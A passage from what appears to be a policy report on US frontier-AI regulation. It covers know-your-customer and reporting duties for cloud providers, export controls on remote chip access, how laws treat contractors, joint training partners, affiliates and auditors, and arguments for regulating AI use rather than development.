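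Cloud companies can also lose business to foreign rivals that ask customers fewer questions. Egan and Heim accept that an American scheme could, on its own, push customers who value privacy towards countries with lighter rules. They propose starting in the United States, where most of the market is, and seeking matching rules abroad. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of power, then enough for a large training run, and that most belonged to leading American technology companies. Ten megawatts supports roughly 7,000 chips of that generation. At the speed assumed here, those chips would need over a year to perform 10^26 operations, so fewer sites can now host a frontier run in a reasonable time. This makes it harder for a frontier developer to move, but a customer with modest needs can still leave easily.

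The strongest objection is that a provider often cannot tell what its customer is doing. Chip-hours look much the same whether the customer is training a model or running one for the public. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a company that used the 300-billion-parameter model to process 170 trillion tokens would also pass 10^26 operations without training anything. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

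Egan and Heim propose treating billing data as a reason to ask questions, with the type of cluster and its network as further clues. This seems right, but it limits what the law can fairly demand of providers. They can reliably record who rented 75 million chip-hours, but they cannot judge whether the resulting model would help someone build a weapon. If the law fined them for guessing wrong, they would refuse customers or pry into their work.

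Some customers will try to evade the checks. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began splitting them into smaller ones, and Congress made the practice a crime. A developer could likewise divide its work among five providers, so that each saw only about a fifth of it, too little to trigger a warning. Egan and Heim reply that developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster, and that providers could compare records if the antitrust authorities allowed it. The first point is weaker for work done in stages, because a developer can carry out the main training with one provider and then copy the parameters to another for reinforcement learning.

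Some of the industry has supported such rules, including Microsoft, which called for know-your-customer rules for advanced AI in 2023. But a company that large can absorb the cost far more easily than a small cloud provider can, so its support is limited evidence that the rules would be cheap for everyone.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, to require reports from two groups.

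Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model parameters and how the models performed in safety tests. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold would have covered some of the specialised biology models that the state laws miss.

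The second group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The requirement applied whether or not the owner rented the machines out, so Google would have had to report a cluster that it kept for itself. But owners did not have to name their customers.

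The capacity test would also have missed some frontier training runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a theoretical maximum of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The 50,000 chips in the running example could train a frontier model in two months, but their combined maximum would be about 5 × 10^19 operations a second, half the threshold of 10^20. The order did not specify which kind of number to use, but even with less precise 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed, the cluster would fall just under the threshold.

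In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit reports. On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that required them.

### Two proposed Commerce rules

The order also required Commerce to write rules for cloud providers with foreign customers. Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024, combining this task with an older one from Executive Order 13984. President Trump signed that order in January 2021, and it called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers to make cyberattacks easier to trace.

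The identity checks would have applied to American providers and to the foreign companies that resell their services. Providers would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign, which would have meant asking American customers too. For each foreign customer, they would have had to collect and verify details such as name, address, means of payment and internet address, and identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own the customer. They would also have had to certify their procedures to Commerce each year. There was no minimum amount of computing, so a student in Nairobi who rented a small server would have been checked.

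If a provider knew that a foreign customer was paying for a training run that could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, it would also have had to report the customer and the run to Commerce within 15 days. Under the interim test in Executive Order 14110, a model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company using the 50,000 chips in the example would meet the first threshold but not the second, at least in 16-bit arithmetic.

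Commerce had not finalized the proposal when Trump rescinded Order 14110. The rescission removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, but it did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, which the identity checks are based on. Egan and Heim had recommended building on the 2021 order, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones for those near the frontier. The proposal followed that pattern only in part, because its heavier duty covered only foreign customers.

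The second proposal came in September 2024, after a pilot survey, and would have made the reporting by developers and cluster owners permanent. It applied to American citizens and companies, and to anyone else located in the United States. They would have had to notify Commerce each quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or had acquired, built or come into possession of a cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second and connections faster than 300 gigabits a second, or if they planned to do either within six months. The connection threshold had previously been 100 gigabits a second. Commerce would then have sent questions on topics such as safety tests and the protection of parameters, and the company would have had 30 days to reply.

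Commerce expected the proposal to cover no more than 15 companies, which would have kept the burden small. As under the order, a cloud provider would have had to report its machines but not its customers. A customer that carried out a large training run on those machines would have been responsible for reporting it. A developer could therefore have stayed hidden by not reporting, since the provider's filing would not have exposed it. The proposal was also unfinished when Trump rescinded the order it was meant to carry out.

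### S.B. 1047's rules for cluster operators

California's S.B. 1047 came closest to the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, because it covered domestic customers as well as foreign ones. According to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's duties for cloud providers applied to anyone operating a cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second and connections faster than 100 gigabits a second.

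The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to have written procedures for:

- recording the customer's identity and business purpose
- assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keeping the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with dates and times
- storing these records for seven years and giving them to the state on request
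- being able to shut down any resources in use for training a covered model

The operator could measure the trigger, which partly answers the objection about imposing duties on operators who lack knowledge. The operator also had to assess the customer's intentions, but it could start by asking and would not have had to inspect the customer's files.

But the June text set no time period for the trigger. A customer with 5,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations after about 19 months, and it was unclear whether that customer was using enough computing power from the first day or only near the end. An operator could have solved the problem by checking every large customer at the start, which would have taken little extra work because large customers sign contracts anyway.

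The shutdown rule was less strict than its name suggests, because it required operators to be able to switch off a training run but did not specify when they had to do so. A court could order a shutdown at the attorney general's request, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Cloud providers can already suspend accounts, so adding the shutdown capability would have required little extra work.

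The bill also required cluster operators to publish a uniform price schedule and banned unlawful discrimination in prices or access. These rules concerned competition more than safety, though they could have helped a small developer whose provider was also a rival.

The penalties in the June version made more sense for developers than for cloud companies. The maximum fine depended on the cost of the covered model, so a cloud company that lost a customer's records would have faced a higher maximum if the customer's model had been more expensive, even though the failure was the same. None of these rules took effect, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and California did not include them in S.B. 53.

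### S. 5616 in the Senate

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department and let it block the release of dangerous frontier models. It covered more of the supply chain than any other American proposal described here. Senator Mitt Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024 with one other Republican and three members of the Democratic caucus.

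Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have had to follow know-your-customer standards in transactions with foreign persons. They would have had to collect and keep each customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners, along with where the customer would use the product, and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Owners of data centres with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report the centres' locations and owners. Breaking any of these rules would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day.

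The bill set no minimum purchase for cloud services, so it covered many harmless foreign customers, such as a French florist renting space for a website. But it counted any company organised under American law as a US person, whoever owned it, which let the most worrying customers avoid the checks. A Chinese developer could have set up a Delaware subsidiary for a few hundred dollars, and the provider could have rented that subsidiary 100,000 chips without any checks. The requirement to collect beneficial ownership information would not have caught this, because it applied only when the customer was a foreign person.

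The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days after its introduction.

| Measure | Who in the cloud business | Trigger | Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Owners of large clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second | Report location and computing power | Rescinded January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Providers and foreign resellers | Any foreign customer; a foreign customer's large training run | Verify identity; report the run within 15 days | Not final when the order fell |
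| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Owners of large clusters | Capacity above 10^20 operations a second, in place or planned within six months | Notify Commerce quarterly; answer its questions | Not final when the order fell |
| S.B. 1047, June 2024 version | Operators of large clusters | Any customer using enough compute for a covered model | Identify the customer; assess intent; keep records; be able to shut down | Vetoed September 2024 |
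| S. 5616 | Providers, chip sellers and data-centre owners | Any foreign customer; capacity of 10^20 operations a second | Identify customers; report risky ones; report large sites | Lapsed January 2025 |

A better safety rule would be based on a customer's total computing use, regardless of nationality or cluster size. It could require providers to give a regulator the name of any customer that bought more than 10^25 operations in a year, which costs about $14 million at the prices assumed here. Providers would not have to judge what the customer was doing. The regulator could add up a customer's purchases from several providers, which would catch much of the splitting between them, and could ask the customer whether it was training a frontier model. Customers who only run models would get some unnecessary questions, but answering them would be a small burden for a company that spends $14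 million a year on computing.

### What binds cloud companies now

For years, American export law hardly applied to cloud services. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company access to chips that nobody could ship to that company without a licence.

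The bureau narrowed this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Such a rule binds companies at once, while the agency still takes comments and may revise it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. The release also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

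The text itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" where older rules had "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, to send them on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when two conditions hold:

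- The chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The exporter or other party making the transfer has "knowledge" of this.

In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts can still be found to have knowledge. The rule therefore calls for chip exporters and data centres to thoroughly check their customers, including direct and indirect owners. The ultimate-parent test also closes the gap in S. 5616 by treating a Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

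Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of total processing performance. Export rules calculate this figure for each chip by multiplying its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the H100:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This cluster is tiny by frontier standards. At the speed assumed earlier, its 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold in S.B. 1047 equals about 1.6 billion units in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 130 times the export threshold. The export threshold also measures only capacity, so a company could rent 700 chips for five years without crossing it but would cross it by renting 800 for a weekend.

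Suppose an operator rents a Shenzhen-based developer 400 H100s at a data centre in Thailand and 400 more at a site in Brazil. If the two sites share work and data as a single system, the rule treats them as linked and adds their chips together. The total is about 12.7 million units, so the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines they use for Chinese customers from the rest, and expects how the rule adds up sites to be a key subject of comments.

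The licence requirement can also apply long after a chip has left the United States. If the Thai operator bought its chips for local customers and later offers 800 of them to the Shenzhen developer, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

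The bureau applies stricter rules to five countries from which it thinks chips are especially likely to reach China. Any export of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. In the example, a Thai operator would need a licence to buy more chips even if it served only Thai hospitals, while Amazon would not.

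Because the duty applies to American chips regardless of who operates them, it largely avoids the objection that it would give foreign rivals an advantage. A cloud company in Singapore and an American company operating there need the same licence to serve a large Chinese customer with American chips. The Singaporean company gains an advantage only if it can do the work with chips that American export law doesn't cover. A rule requiring only American providers to check their customers could give foreign rivals an advantage even when they use American chips.

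The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule still regulates the movement of chips, so it covers remote use only where somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad. If a company in Shenzhen rents chips that have never left a data centre in Virginia, there appears to be no export to license. More broadly, according to Wiley's alert, the rule narrows the old exception for cloud services but doesn't entirely abandon it.

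The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access itself. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could require licences for remote access and penalise companies for it, including when they allowed it through negligence. Criminal cases would require the same proof of intent as they do now.

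The bill would authorize Commerce to write regulations, and no cloud provider would have to check anyone until it did. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill covers American goods, software and technology, which extends the power well beyond chips. An AI model is software, so Commerce could perhaps control which foreigners use a model that a developer offers over the internet. In that case the regulations would bind the developer.

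The House has passed versions of this bill in two successive Congresses, first in September 2024 (Akin Gump, *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, 2024) and again on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It had not become law by late June, when FDD Action endorsed it. The November rule may have made it less urgent, since Commerce has shown it can restrict much of the overseas trade under its existing powers.

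### Why an export duty is not a safety duty

The two kinds of duty overlap a little in purpose. The bureau's reasons for the November rule include the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyberattacks, which are also central concerns of the frontier laws. But the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from certain countries to train and run advanced models at all. Whether a customer needs a licence does not depend on how it evaluates its model or protects it from theft, so a Chinese developer needs one even if its safety framework is excellent, while an American developer with no framework does not.

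The triggers differ even more. This table compares the November rule with the cluster rules in the June version of S.B. 1047. It assumes H100 chips and, for S.B. 1047, a California cluster of more than 100,000 chips.

| Customer and use | Must the operator act under S.B. 1047's cluster rules? | Does the November rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American start-up trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in California | Yes | No |
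| Chinese developer does the same in California | Yes | Apparently not, if the chips have stayed in the United States |
| Chinese developer rents 800 chips in Thailand to run a chatbot | No | Yes |
| Chinese online shop rents 800 chips in Thailand to recommend products | No | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
| French developer trains a frontier model in France | No | No, unless a Chinese or other embargoed company is its ultimate parent |

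The first row matters most for domestic safety. The provider may have the start-up's name, its payment details and a good estimate of its training compute, but neither the frontier laws nor the November rule requires it to pass any of this on, so if the start-up fails to report its model, the state has to find out some other way.

The export rule could still make a later safety duty cheaper to meet. Data centres abroad must now find out who owns their large customers and track how much computing power each one can use. Egan and Heim thought the government could build further rules on this kind of knowledge, such as requiring customers to show they follow safe development practices before they get access. American providers with overseas sites will have to build systems to collect this information there anyway. Extending those systems to large customers at home, which no law requires, would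 mostly take more staff time.

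## Covering contractors, partners and auditors

Besides cloud providers, developers get help from companies that run training for them, sell them data, share a training run with them or audit their safety work. US frontier laws and bills regulate auditors directly. The other companies have a developer's duties only if they count as developers themselves. Under S.B. 53, that depends on who "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model and on who used the computing power.

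### Contractors that run training or supply data

Suppose a bank hires an engineering firm to train a frontier model on rented chips. The bank sets the goal, pays for everything and keeps the model, so it initiated the training. The firm's engineers start the run and monitor it, so the firm trained the model in the ordinary sense. The act, read literally, could make both frontier developers.

The act also requires that a developer "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that rents chips must count as using them, or S.B. 53 would miss many of the companies it is aimed at. Use therefore seems to depend on who directs and pays for the computing, which suggests that the bank meets this requirement. The text reproduced by AGORA also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and this model belongs to the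 bank. A court would probably treat only the bank as the developer, which is sensible because the bank decides whether to release the model and the firm may no longer be involved by then.

But the engineering firm can't be certain of this. If it did count as a developer, handing the finished model to the bank might count as deployment, and the firm would then have to produce a transparency report on a model it doesn't own.

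The final text of S.B. 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), might have produced the opposite result. It defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training" of a covered model, which describes the firm better than the bank. A rich client could have argued that its small contractor had all the duties. The word "initiated" in S.B. 53 makes that argument much harder.

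Cursor had this kind of help with Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the interviewer says Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks spent months "moonlighting at Cursor" to support the training infrastructure. Composer 2 was probably too small to be a frontier model. If it had been large enough, Cursor would have been the developer, because Cursor led the research and owned the product.

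Suppliers of data or human feedback are easier to classify. A firm that pays chemists to write sample answers, or to pick the better of two replies, has neither trained the model nor started its training. It also can't change the model, so requiring a safety framework from it would make little sense. But its workers may see dangerous answers months before release, which is a good reason to protect them if they report what they see.

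### The run that Cursor shared with SpaceXAI

In May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI unit SpaceX gained by merging with xAI in February. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the new model uses ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, which took an estimated 3.9 × 10^25 operations, the new model would take about 3.9 × 10^26, nearly four times the frontier threshold.

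The model was probably Grok 4.5, released on 8 July. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that the training used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Even 20,000 of these chips, at an assumed 10^15 operations per second each, would pass the threshold in 58 days.

The companies described their roles differently over time. When the partnership began in April, Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and its team would use xAI's Colossus machines. By that description, Cursor was an ordinary cloud customer, and xAI would have had no developer duties. By May, Cursor was describing "our combined data and training techniques". In June, SpaceX said that SpaceXAI had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* adds that the training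 included trillions of tokens of Cursor's own data, which record how programmers work with coding agents.

Cursor therefore contributed data, methods and staff, while SpaceXAI contributed the chips and its own data and methods. It is less clear who made the decisions or paid for the computing. According to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, the merger filing mentions a "Compute Agreement" of 19 April but doesn't disclose its terms.

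If the later statements are accurate, both companies trained the model and both were probably frontier developers. Cursor would have been only a supplier if it had just handed over its data, but it said that it also trained the model. SpaceXAI also did more than rent out machines. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI leases the same computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, but leasing doesn't make it the developer of their models.

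The main uncertainty is how much computing power each partner "used". If a court credited each partner with the whole run, both would be covered. If it divided the run between them, Cursor would be covered only if its share was more than about 26 percent. Dividing a smaller run could leave neither partner covered, the same gap that arises when two companies train a model one after the other. Crediting each partner with the whole run is the better reading, because each set out to train the whole model. S.B. 1047 addressed this more directly by defining a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". California could copy that definition into S.B. 53.

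Both companies offered Grok 4.5 to customers, so as developers both would have had to publish a transparency report. They could each post the same model card, because the act accepts a report that is part of a longer document. Having two developers is more useful for incident reporting. If SpaceXAI were the only developer and Cursor's engineers were the first to discover a serious incident, the act would not require Cursor to tell the state.

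The July House text of the FRONTIER Act avoids much of this uncertainty in an emergency. An order suspending a model would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer in the suspended activity. A contractor that knowingly continued a suspended training run could owe up to $10 million a day, even if it wasn't a developer. A cloud provider that knowingly kept the machines running for the run might owe the same.

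### Affiliates and minority shareholders

When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor was still SpaceX's "soon-to-be subsidiary", according to Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. In April SpaceX had obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year, or else pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). An option to buy a company doesn't normally give the holder control of it, so in early July Cursor's size under S.B. 53 probably depended on its own revenue alone. Cursor has since announced that the acquisition is complete, so SpaceX's revenue now counts as well.

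S.B. 53 counts the revenue of a developer and all its affiliates toward the $500 million threshold for large frontier developers. Suppose a laboratory earned $20 million, a sister company earned $200 million and their parent earned $350 million from its own business. Their combined revenue is $570 million, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model, even though none of the three companies passes the threshold alone.

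The next table applies the rule to a laboratory that earns $80 million a year and has trained a frontier model. The other companies in the table each earn $10 billion.

| Who owns the laboratory | Revenue that counts | Status in California |
|---|---|---|
| Its founders | $80 million | Small |
| One large company owns all of it | $10.08 billion | Large |
| One large company owns 60 percent and controls it | $10.08 billion | Large |
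| One large company owns 20 percent and has no say in management | $80 million | Small |
| Two large companies own half each | Unclear | Depends on whether either controls it |

The act counts all of a controlling owner's revenue and none of a passive shareholder's, but it doesn't define "control." Federal securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting shares, a contract or other means. If a court applied that definition, a company with 40 percent of the shares might have control when thousands of small investors held the rest.

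Ignoring passive shareholders is reasonable if the revenue test is meant to measure whether a laboratory can afford to comply, because they have no obligation to pay for its safety staff. But a large company can still finance a laboratory, supply its chips and buy most of what it produces without the laboratory taking on the full set of duties. The FRONTIER Act's spending test handles this better because it counts any investor money the laboratory spends on AI development, whoever controls the laboratory. The laboratory would still have to meet the revenue test to reach the large tier.

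The affiliate rule in S.B. 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing operations. A corporate group might therefore try to split a training run between two subsidiaries. This probably wouldn't work, because a parent that ordered both parts would have initiated the training of the whole model.

### Contractors who report a danger

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the whistleblower protections in S.B. 53 as covering "certain employees of frontier developers". These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protections don't extend to an outside firm's staff, even those who do the same work.

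Some freelancers may still qualify. The whistleblower chapter is part of California's Labor Code, which generally treats a paid worker as an employee unless the hiring company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A freelance safety tester at an AI company would have a good argument that she is its employee. An employee of a testing firm would have a much weaker one, because she works for that firm and not the AI company. California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports a violation of the law, but a dangerous model may not involve one.

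S.B. 1047 would have protected her by prohibiting developers and their contractors or subcontractors from silencing or punishing an employee who took such information to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. California should restore this protection. It would burden contractors very little, since it mainly requires them not to retaliate, and their staff may know about a danger that the developer would prefer to keep quiet.

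### Auditors

Under S.B. 53, outsiders have few ways to check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. An auditor with access to internal records can check, but the public can't see those records and so can't easily judge the auditor's work. If a law required audits but set no rules for auditors, a developer could hire the least demanding one. Such an audit might be worse than none, because it would reassure people without good reason.

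S.B. 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists these audits among the stricter requirements that S.B. 53 left out. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires audits from January 2028 and, as CSIS reads it, also binds the auditors.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. A very large developer would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a verification body |
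|---|---|---|
| Who must arrange it | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| What it examines | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether its precautions are adequate |
| Licence | None | From the Commerce Department |
| Independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer; payment can't depend on the results | Must show independence from the AI industry; Commerce writes the detailed rules |
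| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Every six months |
| Who receives the full report first | The developer | The developer and Commerce at the same time |

Under the last row, a developer couldn't hide or soften a bad assessment before the regulator saw it. Commerce could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verification body that hired them, so the body couldn't give the sensitive work to a less independent firm.

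The main worry is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act prohibits paying a compliance auditor more for a good result, but a developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. Few companies need these audits, so an auditor might have only a few clients. If it had three equal clients, it would lose a third of its income when one left. Financial auditing has had a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act's ban on a "financial interest" would prevent compliance auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit.

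Individual auditors may also have conflicts of interest. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a large developer, and some may own shares in it or hope to return. The bill requires compliance audit reports to disclose such conflicts but doesn't clearly prohibit them. A strict ban might leave too few qualified people, at least at first. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether there are enough verification bodies and how independent they are.

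A verification body could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives it a good reason to record the problems it finds in writing. The threat of a lawsuit would add little to this incentive, because the bill makes licensed bodies immune from claims over a catastrophe. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

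Some immunity is probably necessary, since one disaster could bankrupt an auditor and few firms would accept that risk. But the bill sets no civil penalty for a verification body that misleads the government, so the main deterrent is the threat of losing its licence. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but carelessness isn't. A moderate fine would penalise careless reports without bankrupting auditors.

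None of these federal rules will apply to the auditors whom six companies have promised to hire by 31 December 2026 under the nonbinding White House accord. An auditor's access and independence will depend largely on its contract with the developer. A multi-year contract that the developer couldn't end over an unwelcome finding would remove much of the pressure on the auditor to be lenient. The companies could also publish the fees and the terms for ending the contract, so that outsiders could judge the auditor's independence.

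## Regulating use instead of development

Frontier AI rules cover contractors, auditors and cloud providers because of their work for developers. Some people would rather leave developers mostly alone and put the duties on whoever uses AI for a particular purpose, such as a bank deciding on a loan or an employer choosing whom to interview. Colorado and Texas have passed laws that partly do this.

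### The case for rules on use

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) states the position in full. Matt Perault works at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He writes that governments have long "regulated technology based on how it's used, not how it's made". If somebody attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker rather than regulating how hammers are made. Lawmakers also didn't regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but using them for fraud was still illegal.

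The argument depends on the fact that the same output can be harmless or harmful. A request for a friendly email asking customers to confirm their account details could come from a bank or from a fraudster posing as one. The developer often can't tell which of them is asking, so its model has to refuse both or help both. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* and concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

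Many of the uses that worry people are already regulated. Lenders may not discriminate by race or sex, and they must give reasons when they refuse credit. Employers may not discriminate in hiring, whether a manager or a program picks the candidates. Doctors need licences, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices that contain AI. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to confirm that such laws apply to AI, and to give enforcement agencies more money and technical staff. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* says, "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target." Making every toolmaker assess the risk of fraud mostly burdens people who would never commit it, whereas a law against fraud applies to those who do.

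Rules on development can also slow research. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues argue that such rules are hard to define and easy to get around, and that uncertainty about them already discourages open-source releases. Jeremy Howard, an open-source AI researcher, objected to S.B. 1047 on related grounds in 2024, urging lawmakers to regulate products built on a model rather than the model's release.

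This argument is more convincing for some laws than for others. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the law has no size threshold, so open-source projects and start-ups have the same duty as frontier labs. The frontier laws are narrower. For example, a university group that studies smaller models has no duties under S.B. 53.

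The complaint about definitions is fairer. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* quotes a speaker who asks whether a derived model's compute should include the operations used to train the original model. S.B. 53 leaves that question open for companies like Airbnb. But use is hard to define too. Colorado's new law has to state that calculators, spell-checkers and some spreadsheets are not automated decision-making technology.

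a16z has a financial interest in light rules for start-ups, and its staff and guests have done much of the arguing. In Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they don't yet understand. Among officials, Governor Newsom took up part of the case when he complained that S.B. 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which ignores it as well.

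### Two meanings of "deploy"

S.B. 53 defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model to use, change, copy or build into other software, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines it almost identically. In laws about use, a deployer is instead a business that uses an AI system on or for other people, though neither Colorado nor Texas defines the verb "deploy".

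Suppose a bank in Denver rents a frontier model to answer customers' questions on its website. Under S.B. 53, the developer has deployed the model by giving the bank access. The bank probably hasn't deployed it, because its customers get answers about their accounts rather than a model they can use as they like. Even if a court decided that typing a question counts as use, the bank would have no duties, because the law requires frontier developers to publish the report at release and the bank hasn't trained a model.

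The bank's status in Colorado will depend on how it uses the model's output. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that materially influences a "consequential decision". This means a decision about a person's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, or about terms bad enough to limit that access.

| What the bank uses the rented model for | Is the bank a deployer in Colorado? |
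|---|---|
| Answering questions about fees and opening hours | No, because this decides nothing of consequence |
| Summarising a loan file for an officer, without a score or recommendation | No |
| Scoring loan applications | Yes, if the score affects the outcome |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes, if the ranking affects the outcome |
| Checking for fraud | No, because fraud prevention is exempt |

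Under S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the bank would have no duties in any of these cases.

Some uses don't fit any row of the table. Suppose the bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she wouldn't qualify for a mortgage, so she never applies. The Colorado law exempts a chatbot that nobody configured or intended for consequential decisions, if a usage policy prohibits using its output in them. If the bank's chatbot met those conditions, the bank would probably have no obligations to her under the act.

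### Colorado's law after the delays

Colorado passed its first AI Act in 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to 30 June. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went ahead (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed S.B. 26-189, which replaced the original act before it had ever applied. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's legal challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

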